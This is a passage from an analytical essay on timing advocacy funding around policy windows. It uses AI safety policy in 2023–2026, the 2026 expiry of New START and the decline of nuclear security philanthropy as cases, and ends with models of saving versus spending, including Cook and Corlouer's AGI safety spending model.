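Leicht's main example is biological weapons. Advocates wanted to make AI risk concrete, and the idea that a chatbot might help someone create a pathogen did that well. Most organisations included caveats in writing, but these dropped out in hurried meetings and press coverage, and some officials came away thinking the danger was much closer than the evidence justified. When tests suggested that existing models gave only limited help, the groups that had relied on this example lost credibility. He worried that officials would discount the next warning, which might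 be better founded.

He also thought that rules for future systems were bound to be unpopular. Companies have to do the paperwork immediately, while the benefit is avoiding a disaster some years later. California's SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm, failed in 2024 and left an organised opposition ready to oppose similar bills.

Leicht doesn't name the officials who lost trust or measure how much trust the groups lost, so his account is an informed insider's judgement. He was also describing the models of 2023 and 2024, and he accepted that the risks were real, so the warnings may have been early rather than wrong. Whether advocates should have protected their credibility depends on whether they would get another chance to influence policy. Leicht conceded that if this was the only window, or if AI was going to become dangerous in one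 sudden jump, they should have pushed even harder for binding rules.

In 2023 nobody could know which was true. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights and strongly disliked the focus on extinction, told Politico that people felt Congress would give them one chance and then stop paying attention.

Political interest fell quickly. The summits after Bletchley and Seoul dropped safety from their titles, and at the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, said "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, suggests several possible reasons, including changes of government and a stronger sense of competition over AI, none of which has much to do with how advocates behaved.

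### What lasted

| Policy | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023) | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | The Commerce Department restructured and renamed it in June 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | The Labour government kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Still law, with obligations for developers of general-purpose models |
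| California's SB 1047 (2024) | The governor vetoed it, then signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025 |

The executive order was the quickest to adopt and the easiest to undo. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO*, 2025), and a second order required officials to review everything that agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). In April 2024, RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent.

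The US institute survived partly because its legal foundation was separate from the order, as The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* noted at the time. It is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, describes the core mission as continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a real change of priorities, from reducing long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness.

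The center remains the industry's main contact in government for testing, according to NIST (2025), the federal standards agency that houses it. The purpose of the testing changed more than the testing itself. The center may not have enough staff to do the testing, and Lawfare doubts that it could review every new model in a busy quarter.

A change of government did much less damage in Britain, where Labour kept the institute the Conservatives had founded. Leicht treated it as the main exception to a disappointing record. He thought advocates everywhere should have concentrated on building similar institutions, which gave industry little to oppose and could offer trusted advice when the next policy window opened.

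Binding law passed where a bill was already moving or where legislators tried again. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so safety advocates could press to add rules on general-purpose models to an existing bill. They won those rules, although Leicht thought the fight had used up much political goodwill. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law in 2025. Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws failed because members of both parties defended the states' authority, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). Trump then pursued the same goal by executive order, and a House draft published in June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years.

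Some of the ideas in the revoked order have also come back. In May, Fortune (2026) described Trump's team as close to adopting many Biden-era AI policies. In June he signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days with new models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026), though it rejects mandatory licensing (Akin, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, 2026). So 2023 was not the only chance, which supports Leicht's view that credibility was worth saving. But the June order also counts against his wider argument, since early advocacy evidently did not stop a hostile administration from returning to the subject.

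### Whether more capacity would have helped

More of the policy capacity that advocates already had would probably have changed little. The White House had enough outside help to write a long executive order, and a better-drafted one would have been just as easy to revoke. The American groups also had far more private money than the British taskforce's nonprofit partners needed, yet the British institution fared better after a change of government because both main parties were willing to keep it.

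A law passed by Congress would have been harder to reverse. The most realistic candidate was a small bill to establish the US institute in law, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved in July 2024 but Congress did not pass. A different sort of capacity might have helped here, namely the people on Hazell's list with long experience in Washington and friends in both parties. If a few more of them had been in place by 2022, they could have sought Republican sponsors before the order made AI safety look like a Biden project.

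That is still a guess. The parties split control of Congress in 2023 and 2024, Cruz was the senior Republican on the committee that handled the bill, and a presidential election was months away. An extra $10 million in the summer of 2023 would have come too late to build the missing relationships with Republicans. The same sum in 2019 might have built some of them, if a funder had known to spend it on Republican staff as well as researchers.

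## The expiry of New START and the shrinking nuclear policy field

Nuclear arms control advocates knew five years in advance when their policy window would come. In February 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START by five years, the only extension the treaty allowed, so it would expire on 5 February 2026. During those five years, one of the advocates' largest funders left the field.

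The treaty, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, roughly those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. Each country could deploy up to 700 of these missiles and bombers. Each inspected the other's bases, and the two exchanged data on their forces. The limits did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range (tactical) weapons, and China was not a party.

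Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and had not resumed when the treaty lapsed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to keep to the numerical limits. By 2026 advocates were mainly trying to save those limits.

### MacArthur's bet and its evaluation

Between October 2014 and June 2020 the MacArthur Foundation made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations, according to ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020). The grants supported a strategy to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, the foundation put more of its money into protecting existing treaties and norms. It hoped for a stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated global deal on the materials by 2030.

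ORS Impact, an evaluation firm, had worked with the MacArthur Foundation since November 2017. For its 2020 report, it gathered evidence over about a year from interviews, surveys, small-group discussions and grant reports. Other groups analysed how Congress talked about nuclear weapons and built a scorecard of legislation. ORS then compared the evidence with MacArthur's theory of change, the steps by which grants were supposed to lead to the final goal. This design can show where the sequence breaks down, but not what would have happened without the grants. Much of the evidence also came from grantees, who had reason to present their work favourably.

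The early steps had gone fairly well. Grantees had produced credible proposals, reached senior congressional staff and kept unofficial talks between countries going. But they struggled to influence the most senior executive branch officials. Meanwhile, the United States was abandoning several of the agreements the strategy was meant to protect. ORS judged the whole system considerably weaker than when the strategy began. It found "not a clear line of sight" to the 2025 goal unless both outside conditions and the strategy changed. It attributed this partly to the limited role outside groups can play when windows have become "increasingly narrow".

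According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, ORS's evaluation found that grantees had made a significant impact but that there was no clear path to the program's goal. ORS described the gains in protecting treaties as mostly "palliative", meaning that they slowed a decline.

Grantees did better when a government was deciding something. ORS gives four examples. In the United States, grantees contributed to the closure of a South Carolina plant for turning plutonium into reactor fuel, and to a decision to fund research on powering submarines with uranium unsuitable for weapons. They also helped develop options for Japan's surplus plutonium and for long-term storage in Finland. Only the two American examples involved clear government decisions, and the South Carolina plant was billions of dollars over budget, which gave the government its own reason to close it. Still, the grantees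 had expertise ready when officials wanted it. By contrast, their proposals for a global treaty to end production of weapons material and for a moratorium on highly enriched uranium in Latin America never reached formal negotiations.

Judging grantees against goals with deadlines undervalues work done between policy windows, because a group can build real policy capacity for years and still be no closer to a treaty. But a funder also needs some way to distinguish a group that is waiting for an opening from one that is failing. The four examples offer a test, which is whether grantees used the openings that did come. By that test, MacArthur's grantees did reasonably well, though only on narrow technical questions.

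ORS had listed the November 2020 presidential election among the uncertainties that could change the outlook. MacArthur decided to end its nuclear grantmaking at the end of that year, according to the foundation's *a year of critical work and tough calls*. Joe Biden took office a few weeks later and within two weeks agreed to extend New START.

The foundation withdrew gradually, making 52 final grants worth about $30 million between 2021 and 2023. Some of the money supported core organisations and their dialogues with other countries. The rest funded efforts to bring new people into the field, research that questioned the theory of nuclear deterrence, and work on the risks of expanding nuclear power.

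The evaluation covered one strategy, which MacArthur had always intended to be temporary, so the exit should not be treated as a verdict on the whole field. One person who followed the decision attributed it more to internal politics and changing priorities than to the results.

### How much money was left

In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (June 2022), Alexandra Toma, who ran the donor network Peace and Security Funders Group, put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, including $15 million from MacArthur. Toma estimated that Longview Philanthropy's plan to give about $10 million a year would leave a gap of $5 million after MacArthur's last payments in 2023.

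Toma expected MacArthur's exit to do much more damage than an 11% cut might suggest. She had "very high confidence" that it would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". MacArthur gave large, flexible, multi-year grants, and some of its grantees had few other major funders. But Toma was arguing for more nuclear funding, and she did not estimate how many jobs were at risk.

Before anyone tried to fill the gap left by MacArthur's departure, Founders Pledge paid her, as a specialist, to write the paper and find out whether any important work was in danger. *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* says that if none was, donors could spend $7 million on other projects instead.

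The size of the field is uncertain. Longview Philanthropy cited two other estimates when it announced its programme. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, provides more figures, drawing on the funders' network's database.

| Who gives the figure | Period | Total for the year | MacArthur's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy, from the funders' index | 2018 | $51.9 million | 54% |
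| Longview Philanthropy, from ORS Impact | Not stated | $81 million | 45% |
| Forecasting question | 2018 | $83.7 million | Not stated |
| Forecasting question | 2021 | $27.2 million | Not stated |
| Toma | Typical year, as of 2022 | $47 million | About $15 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Latest estimate | About $45 million worldwide | None |

The two totals for 2018 differ by more than $30 million, perhaps partly because a foundation can award several years of money at once and databases may count it all in the first year. The fall to $27.2 million in 2021 may also be partly due to delayed reporting. Toma's average for MacArthur looks about right, since $100.8 million over nearly six years comes to $17.5 million a year.

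Longview Philanthropy puts current funding at about $45 million, close to Toma's total before the exit. Adjusted for inflation, funding has probably fallen by a fifth or more. Longview says less than half of the money goes to the work it considers most relevant.

Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest private funder of nuclear security, having given about $180 million since 1983. MacArthur says its $100 million programme built on $460 million of earlier support over three decades. In April 2025 Carnegie launched the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens. Axios reported in *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) that the consortium would distribute the $10.2 million over two years and soon invite research proposals.

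On 29 January 2026, one week before New START lapsed, the consortium split its first $5.4 million among 12 projects, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The same day, Carnegie announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026)). The two lists overlap, so the combined total is about $10.7 million.

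Very little of this money went to work on the approaching deadline. The 12 consortium projects included war games, models of nuclear war and ways of detecting warheads in orbit. Carnegie's separate grants included $350,000 for unofficial dialogues between American and Russian experts and $500,000 for communications work on arms control and related subjects. None of the grant descriptions mentions keeping New START's limits in force. The consortium announced its plans five months before Putin made the offer that became the main hope of preserving the treaty's limits.

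### From Putin's offer to the Shenzhen summit

On 22 September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's central limits for another year without a formal agreement. Trump called this a "good idea". But the following January he told *The New York Times* of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires." He thought China should be part of a new treaty but said he would make a deal with Russia without China.

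*New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had still not formally answered the offer the day before the treaty lapsed. On 5 February Trump wrote that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty.

There were some signs of restraint. American and Russian representatives meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed keeping to the limits for six months and restarting arms control talks. A Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussions, but no US official did. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported "handshake deal" but saw little agreement on what a later treaty might contain. On 11 February, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Each side had to rely on its own intelligence to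 check the other's compliance.

The administration did not answer Russia's offer of a modest limit and instead pursued a broader one that China had long rejected. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the administration had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability as a route to future arms control. China refused to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" and said that the two countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. The first Trump administration had also tried and failed to bring China into nuclear talks in 2020.

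By summer the talks with Russia had made no progress. A source said in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good"; 2026) that the two countries had no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" because experts would need a long time to negotiate (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026)).

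Contact with China was more active but not clearly more productive. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials had quietly discussed China's growing arsenal and an American allegation that China secretly tested a nuclear device in 2020. In October, officials from the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain met in New York, but none of the five governments said what they discussed. The same week, Yeaw publicly repeated the testing allegation in a presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational".

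On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They did not announce arms control negotiations or set a timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin later acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals.

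More encouragingly, Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. The omission may mean little, because Trump told Fox News the same morning that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in exchange for China halting its build-up, and that this was "a hard thing" for him to do.

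### An opening for both sides

Arms control groups saw the expiry as a chance to persuade governments to maintain some restraint while they negotiated something better. Democrats in both chambers of Congress introduced resolutions that urged Trump to seek a new agreement with Russia, discuss nuclear risks with China and refrain from enlarging the deployed arsenal. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, called for the five recognised nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces and for the United States and Russia to return to sustained talks on a successor to New START.

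Critics of the treaty saw a chance to remove limits they thought no longer suited American needs. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a UN disarmament conference that New START had not covered Russia's larger stock of tactical weapons, and he called this an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States. He also wanted to address China's rapid build-up, and noted that the United States had nuclear weapons in reserve that it could use if the president ordered it. A bipartisan commission created by Congress had already recommended in 2023 that the country prepare to load stored warheads onto its missiles.

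Two days before New START lapsed, Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if Washington ignored Putin's offer and began expanding its own forces. Her argument does not depend on trusting Russia, so it is more useful with sceptical senators than a general appeal for disarmament.

The treaty's critics had the easier task, because the limits would end if the president did nothing. Delay helped defenders of existing policy in most of the lobbying fights that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, but when a treaty is about to expire, delay helps those who want it to end. This is a serious drawback of scheduled windows for advocates of restraint. In the Iran deal campaign of 2015, by contrast, the default favoured the deal's supporters.

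The expiry gave the critics only part of what they wanted. A president can order the military to load stored warheads, but only Congress can fund new weapons. Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, so Democrats will have more power over nuclear spending from January 2027.

### Whether leaving destroyed capacity

The best argument for continuing to fund a field when policy progress is blocked comes from the end of the Cold War. When the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, the United States had no plan for securing Soviet nuclear weapons until specialists at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution devised one. Congress turned it into the Nunn-Lugar programme. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Krepon credits MacArthur and Carnegie with supporting the community behind this work year after year. If the foundations had given up during the tense early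 1980s, some of those specialists might have left the field before the policy window opened.

Krepon used this example to ask donors for money, and Longview does the same. A single great success also can't show how many other years of funding led nowhere. But it does show that a field can suddenly become useful on a problem its funders did not foresee.

The evidence suggests that MacArthur's exit had less dramatic effects than Toma predicted. An evaluation of the final grants, summarised by the MacArthur Foundation, found that many core organisations in the field had made progress in finding new funding. Total giving seems to have fallen modestly. The nearly 500 applications to Carnegie's consortium suggest that many people still wanted to work on nuclear risks.

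None of this measures the loss of experienced people, which was Toma's main worry. Newcomers can submit applications, and an institute can survive while its best analysts leave. The consortium's awards ranged from $190,000 to $680,000 and were for particular projects, so they may not keep specialists employed between projects as well as the flexible grants MacArthur often gave. Nobody seems to have counted the field's experts before and after MacArthur's exit, so a slow loss of people remains quite possible, though a massive and irreversible one looks unlikely.

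The federal government may have lost more. *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes how the government has lost its "pre-negotiation capacity", along with trained staff, working routines and professional relationships. The MacArthur Foundation did not cause these losses, but they make the remaining specialists outside government more valuable if talks begin.

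That value has to be weighed against the cost of waiting. If MacArthur had kept giving its earlier average of $15 million a year after 2023, it would have spent another $45 million by the end of 2026. There were no new limits on American or Russian weapons in those years. The foundation could reasonably have thought that it would do more good elsewhere. Its exit would have been easier to defend if it had first identified the specialists the field could not replace and paid to keep them.

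### Whether more capacity would have mattered

The history of New START itself suggests how much depends on who makes the decision.

| Date | Decision | Who decided on the American side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | Approve the treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Approved by 71 to 26 |
| Early 2021 | Extend it for five years | The president | Biden agreed |
| February 2026 | Keep the limits informally | The president | Trump let the treaty lapse without a formal reply |

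In 2010 advocates had many senators to persuade. Toma counts the treaty among the field's successes, and says it was the only time she could recall in her 15 years in the field that anyone hired a public relations firm to help nuclear experts with their message. In 2021 and 2026 there was no vote to win. The change of president is a far simpler explanation for the different outcomes in those years than the decline in philanthropic funding between them, though the decline could in theory explain them. Biden already wanted to extend the treaty before he took office.

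Another $5 million a year is therefore very unlikely to have kept the limits in place. Much of it would probably have paid for more of the research and dialogue that the field already had. According to the 2020 evaluation, the field lacked influence with the people closest to the president.

Trump may still have been open to persuasion. He had liked Putin's offer at first, he was willing to make a deal without China, and he told Fox News that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons. An adviser he trusted might have persuaded him to reply to Moscow. As in AI policy, a few people with standing among Republicans could have achieved more than many additional analysts. But a funder would have had to start funding such people years earlier, without knowing who would be president in 2026, and could still have failed.

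Involving many governments in a decision does not necessarily help advocates either. Most of the world's countries belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and they meet to review it about every five years. ORS had identified these conferences as the best chance for MacArthur's grantees to influence the treaty system, because civil society groups have a built-in role in them. At the conference that opened in April 2026, France said it would urge the nuclear powers to discuss risk reduction and a halt to producing weapons material. The conference nevertheless failed, as the previous two had. Decisions require consensus, so one government can block the result no matter how many others an advocate has persuaded.

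Outside expertise could matter more once leaders have decided to negotiate. An agreement that satisfied the Trump administration would have to cover Russia's tactical weapons and China's arsenal. Inspectors would need ways to count stored warheads, which New START never required, without learning how the warheads work. Governments would struggle to solve these problems quickly without earlier work, which specialists can do before the politics are favourable. One of the consortium's January grants, for $473,500, pays for an independent estimate of China's nuclear materials and weapons potential, which negotiators could use. After the Shenzhen summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three governments would stay in contact at working level. As of early December, they had not begun negotiations on limiting their arsenals.

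## Keeping money in reserve

MacArthur left the nuclear field without planning to return. Another foundation in its position could invest the money and come back when governments were ready to negotiate. Whether that would do more good than steady giving depends on how often policy windows open, how much more a dollar achieves during one, and what happens to the money in the meantime.

### A rule for saving

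Suppose windows open at random, λ times a year on average, and money held back loses worth at a net rate of δ a year. A dollar spent in a window does m times as much good as a dollar spent now. A wait of t years has a probability density of λe^(−λt), and a dollar held that long keeps e^(−δt) of its worth. Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible waits gives λ/(λ + δ). Saving therefore beats spending when

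mλ/(λ + δ) > 1

or, equivalently, when m is greater than 1 + δ/λ.

| Average wait for a window | λ | m must exceed, if δ = 0.1 | m must exceed, if δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 years | 0.05 | 3 | 7 |

The ten-year row also applies to a funder whose windows open every five years on average but who recognises only half of them in time. For a scheduled window, such as the expiry of a treaty in exactly five years, the thresholds are e^(5δ), or about 1.6 and 4.5. These are higher than in the five-year row because a random window might open as soon as next month.

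The rate δ is how much less useful held money becomes each year, minus what the money earns. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, a δ of 0.1 means that the losses from all causes come to about 15% a year. Some common views about AI imply a δ as high as 0.3. A donor who sees even odds that the decisive events will be over within two years puts the risk that the money will arrive too late at about 35% a year, and subtracting the 5% return leaves 0.3.

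The rule's main weakness is that it treats m as a fact about politics, although m depends largely on earlier spending. In the capacity formula A√(K/x), doubling political opportunity doubles the value of a dollar if spending stays the same, so m is 2. If the field's capacity halved while its funders were saving, m would be only 1.4, and saving would fail even the 1.5 test. Ploughshares could place an extra $2 million in the summer of 2015 because it had already funded a network that could spend it. A funder should therefore apply the rule only to money left over after paying for the capacity a window would require.

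The value of m also falls as a reserve is spent. In the same example, it returns to 1 once the field has quadrupled its spending.

### The case for waiting much longer

Some philanthropists would wait decades or even centuries before giving. The economist Philip Trammell developed the theory behind this idea, known as patient philanthropy. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) considers a donor who shares a cause with other funders but is more patient than they are, meaning it does not value a benefit less merely because it comes later. Such a donor has to consider how the other funders will respond to the timing of its gifts.

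A patient and an impatient foundation might both care about pandemic policy. If the patient one pays for this year's work, the impatient one may spend its money on something else. The patient one may do better to let the impatient one pay now and take over when that foundation's money runs out. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, found that in the simplest settings the more patient funders spend nothing early and the less patient ones spend nothing later. This reasoning is weaker in advocacy, because an analyst trained with one foundation's early grant can make another foundation's later grant more useful.

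Founders Pledge, whose members are entrepreneurs who commit part of their wealth to charity, put the idea into practice in November 2021 by starting the Patient Philanthropy Fund with $1 million, according to its *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. The fund invests in a global share index, and a five-person committee that includes Trammell decides when to spend. Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) gives several reasons for waiting: investments compound, research may reveal better things to fund, and some dangers, such as pandemics, emerge so quickly that a donor needs money at hand.

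Founders Pledge also says that investing a gift and waiting could multiply it by 750,000. That would take about 200 years at 7% a year, the American stock market's average return after inflation over the past century. At 5%, which is closer to the average for shares worldwide since 1900, the gift would grow about 17,000-fold. The gains are modest over periods that matter to today's advocates. Founders Pledge projected that the $2 million it then held would grow to about $16 million by 2054, less than half of what Coefficient gave Redwood Research in a single grant.

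The fund now has about $3.25 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*. It makes one small grant a year to keep its committee in practice. The first grant, for $2,000, paid for Toma's paper on nuclear funding. In September 2025, the fund gave $5,393 to METR, which measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. The four grants the fund has announced total about $12,000.

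In late 2024 Founders Pledge wrote that no need or opportunity since the launch had been large enough to justify a big grant. That period included the whole AI policy moment of 2023. The fund's money would have made little difference to the field, but it was not trivial for a single organisation, since GovAI received $3 million that May. The committee may have been right to expect better opportunities, but outsiders can't easily tell what its members would consider extraordinary if 2023 did not qualify.

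### Drift, loss and arriving too late

The people in charge of a reserve may change their goals over a long wait, which is called value drift. Something similar happened in the nuclear field when the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding it. A donor can guard against drift by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. But strict terms may also stop the trustees from responding to a danger the donor never imagined.

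Some large fortunes will not be available for long. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna intend to give away theirs within their lifetimes, and Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* says their foundation was approaching the rate of spending this requires.

Other donors build up reserves without planning to. Fortune (2026) describes newly rich AI employees who put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that lets them take the tax deduction immediately and choose the charities later. A charity runs the account, so the money can't later go to an election campaign. Still, according to Bridgespan (2024), the median account pays out 9% of its assets a year, a rate that only 11% of private foundations in one survey exceeded in 2023.

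The assets can also disappear, as FTX's did. AI safety could suffer another such loss because so much of its expected funding is in shares of AI companies. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the next wave of money to two stock market listings. Anthropic has since listed. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher.

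Another of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might not matter much, since money for AI safety would be less useful if AI had stalled. That reasoning doesn't apply to biosecurity groups, which depend on some of the same donors and whose problem would be as serious as before. A crash could also weaken the AI industry politically and open a window for regulation just as the advocates' reserve had shrunk.

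Money held in reserve can't help prevent a disaster that happens before it is spent. By 2024, Founders Pledge had acknowledged that faster AI progress was making some donors reconsider patient philanthropy, and it advised them to split their money between the patient fund and another that spends now on catastrophic risks. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which is sympathetic to waiting, concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. The strongest part of the case for waiting, that investments grow, therefore has to be weighed against an unknown future cost.

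Bouchard (2025) raises a different objection in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people now, the recipients could invest it themselves, and at 7% a year it would grow to $8.68 trillion in a century, so a foundation doesn't have to wait on their behalf. This is a good objection to delaying cash transfers but has little bearing on advocacy, because a campaign group can't invest this year's access to a senator and have more of it when a bill comes up.

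### Cook and Corlouer's model

Whether money held in reserve will come too late depends on when the danger arrives. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest.

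Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the degree of control the funder has over how AGI develops, whether through personal connections or through policy, so it overlaps with policy capacity. Money (M), research (R) and influence (I) are stocks that change from year to year. With x for yearly spending on research and y for yearly spending on influence, and a prime for the rate of change, the equations are:

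M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^a · R^b − hR

I′ = c · y^u · I^v − kI

| Symbol | Meaning | Cook's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| r | Yearly growth of unspent money | 20%, falling to 8.5% |
| a, u | Returns to extra spending on research and influence | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| b, v | How far an existing stock makes it cheaper to add more | 0 and 0.3 |
| h, k | Yearly decay of research and influence | 3% and 25% |
| c | Influence that a dollar buys, compared with 2015 | 0.6 in 2022, eventually 0.02 |

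Doubling yearly spending on research raises new research by only 23%, and doubling spending on influence raises new influence by 15%. Influence also fades at a guessed 25% a year, so half of it is gone in 2.8 years and less than a third is left after five. A funder using these guesses can't build influence in one window and expect most of it to survive until the next window without further spending.

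Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness:

S = (wR^ρ + (1 − w)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here w is the weight on research, and ρ says how well one stock can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, while at very low values the scarcer one holds everything back. Cook chose 0.3. The chance that AGI goes well, if it arrives when preparedness is S, follows an S-shaped curve:

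Q = 1/(1 + e^(−g(S − S₀)))

The technical description in Cook and Corlouer's appendix omits the reciprocal, so it would give probabilities above 1, but a simplified version elsewhere in the appendix includes it. S₀ is the level of preparedness at which the chance of success is one half, and g sets the curve's steepness. Extra preparedness helps most in the middle of the curve and little at either end.

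The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive. It therefore chooses x and y over time to maximise the average chance of success across all possible dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

The integral runs from the present onwards. p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and d is a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. Cook and Corlouer solved the problem numerically.

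### Spending rates and the fire alarm

They found that the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year up to 2030, and they put actual spending on AI risk at no more than 3%. The table gives their approximate results for different median dates of AGI. They defined difficulty partly by the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately, which was 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

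| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The best spending schedule improved the chance of success by between 1.6% and 39% over spending a steady 4% a year. These are relative gains, so a 39% gain would raise a 30% chance to about 42%. A simpler policy of spending only the investment returns did nearly as well, and the best schedule usually beat it by 5% to 15%.

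The high rates depend heavily on the dates. In a later test, Cook allowed for uncertainty about almost all the inputs and found that the fixed rate that did best on average was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best policy was about 8% before then and 6% after.

The most relevant part for policy windows is an optional "fire alarm". When it sounds, the funder learns that AGI is exactly T years away and can spend a fraction f of its money, at a constant rate, before then. If z is the yearly amount that goes to research, the research stock ends the period at

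(R^(1−b) + (1 − b)Tz^a)^(1/(1−b))

and influence follows the same pattern. Research and influence do not decay during the alarm, and a and b take new values. Cook expected panic, secrecy and a shortage of people with access to the AI labs, so he guessed very low returns to spending. Doubling the money adds less than 4% to the new research and about 7% to the new influence.

A short alarm, with 10% of the money spent over six months, raised the discounted chance of success by 36% compared with no alarm. A long one, with 20% spent over a year, raised it by 56%. Both figures compare a world with an alarm to one without, with the funder following its best plan in each, so they don't measure the value of holding a reserve. Because extra money brings such low returns, much of the gain probably comes from the first few dollars spent after the alarm and would not need a large reserve.

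Adding the alarm also led the funder to spend more beforehand, which Cook and Corlouer call perhaps unexpected and don't explain. One likely reason is that they assume existing research and influence make last-minute work more productive. In their model, doubling that existing stock raises the output of spending during the alarm by about 23%. Only a tenth or a fifth of the money can be used in time, so saving the rest wouldn't help in the emergency. The result agrees with the Iran case but isn't independent evidence, because it follows from assumptions the modellers chose.

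The alarm results also have a technical flaw. The model changes the exponent on spending when the alarm sounds, so the value of emergency money depends on the units. For example, $400 million spent on research over six months is a rate of $800 million a year. The effect of that spending is about a fifth of what it would be under the ordinary exponent if the rate is measured in millions, but slightly larger than under the ordinary exponent if it is measured in billions. Cook later accepted a criticism from Trammell that the implementation was "subtly problematic", and said he had not recomputed the results. The 36% and 56% are therefore unreliable, but the spending rates in the table assume no alarm and don't have this problem.

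### What the model leaves out

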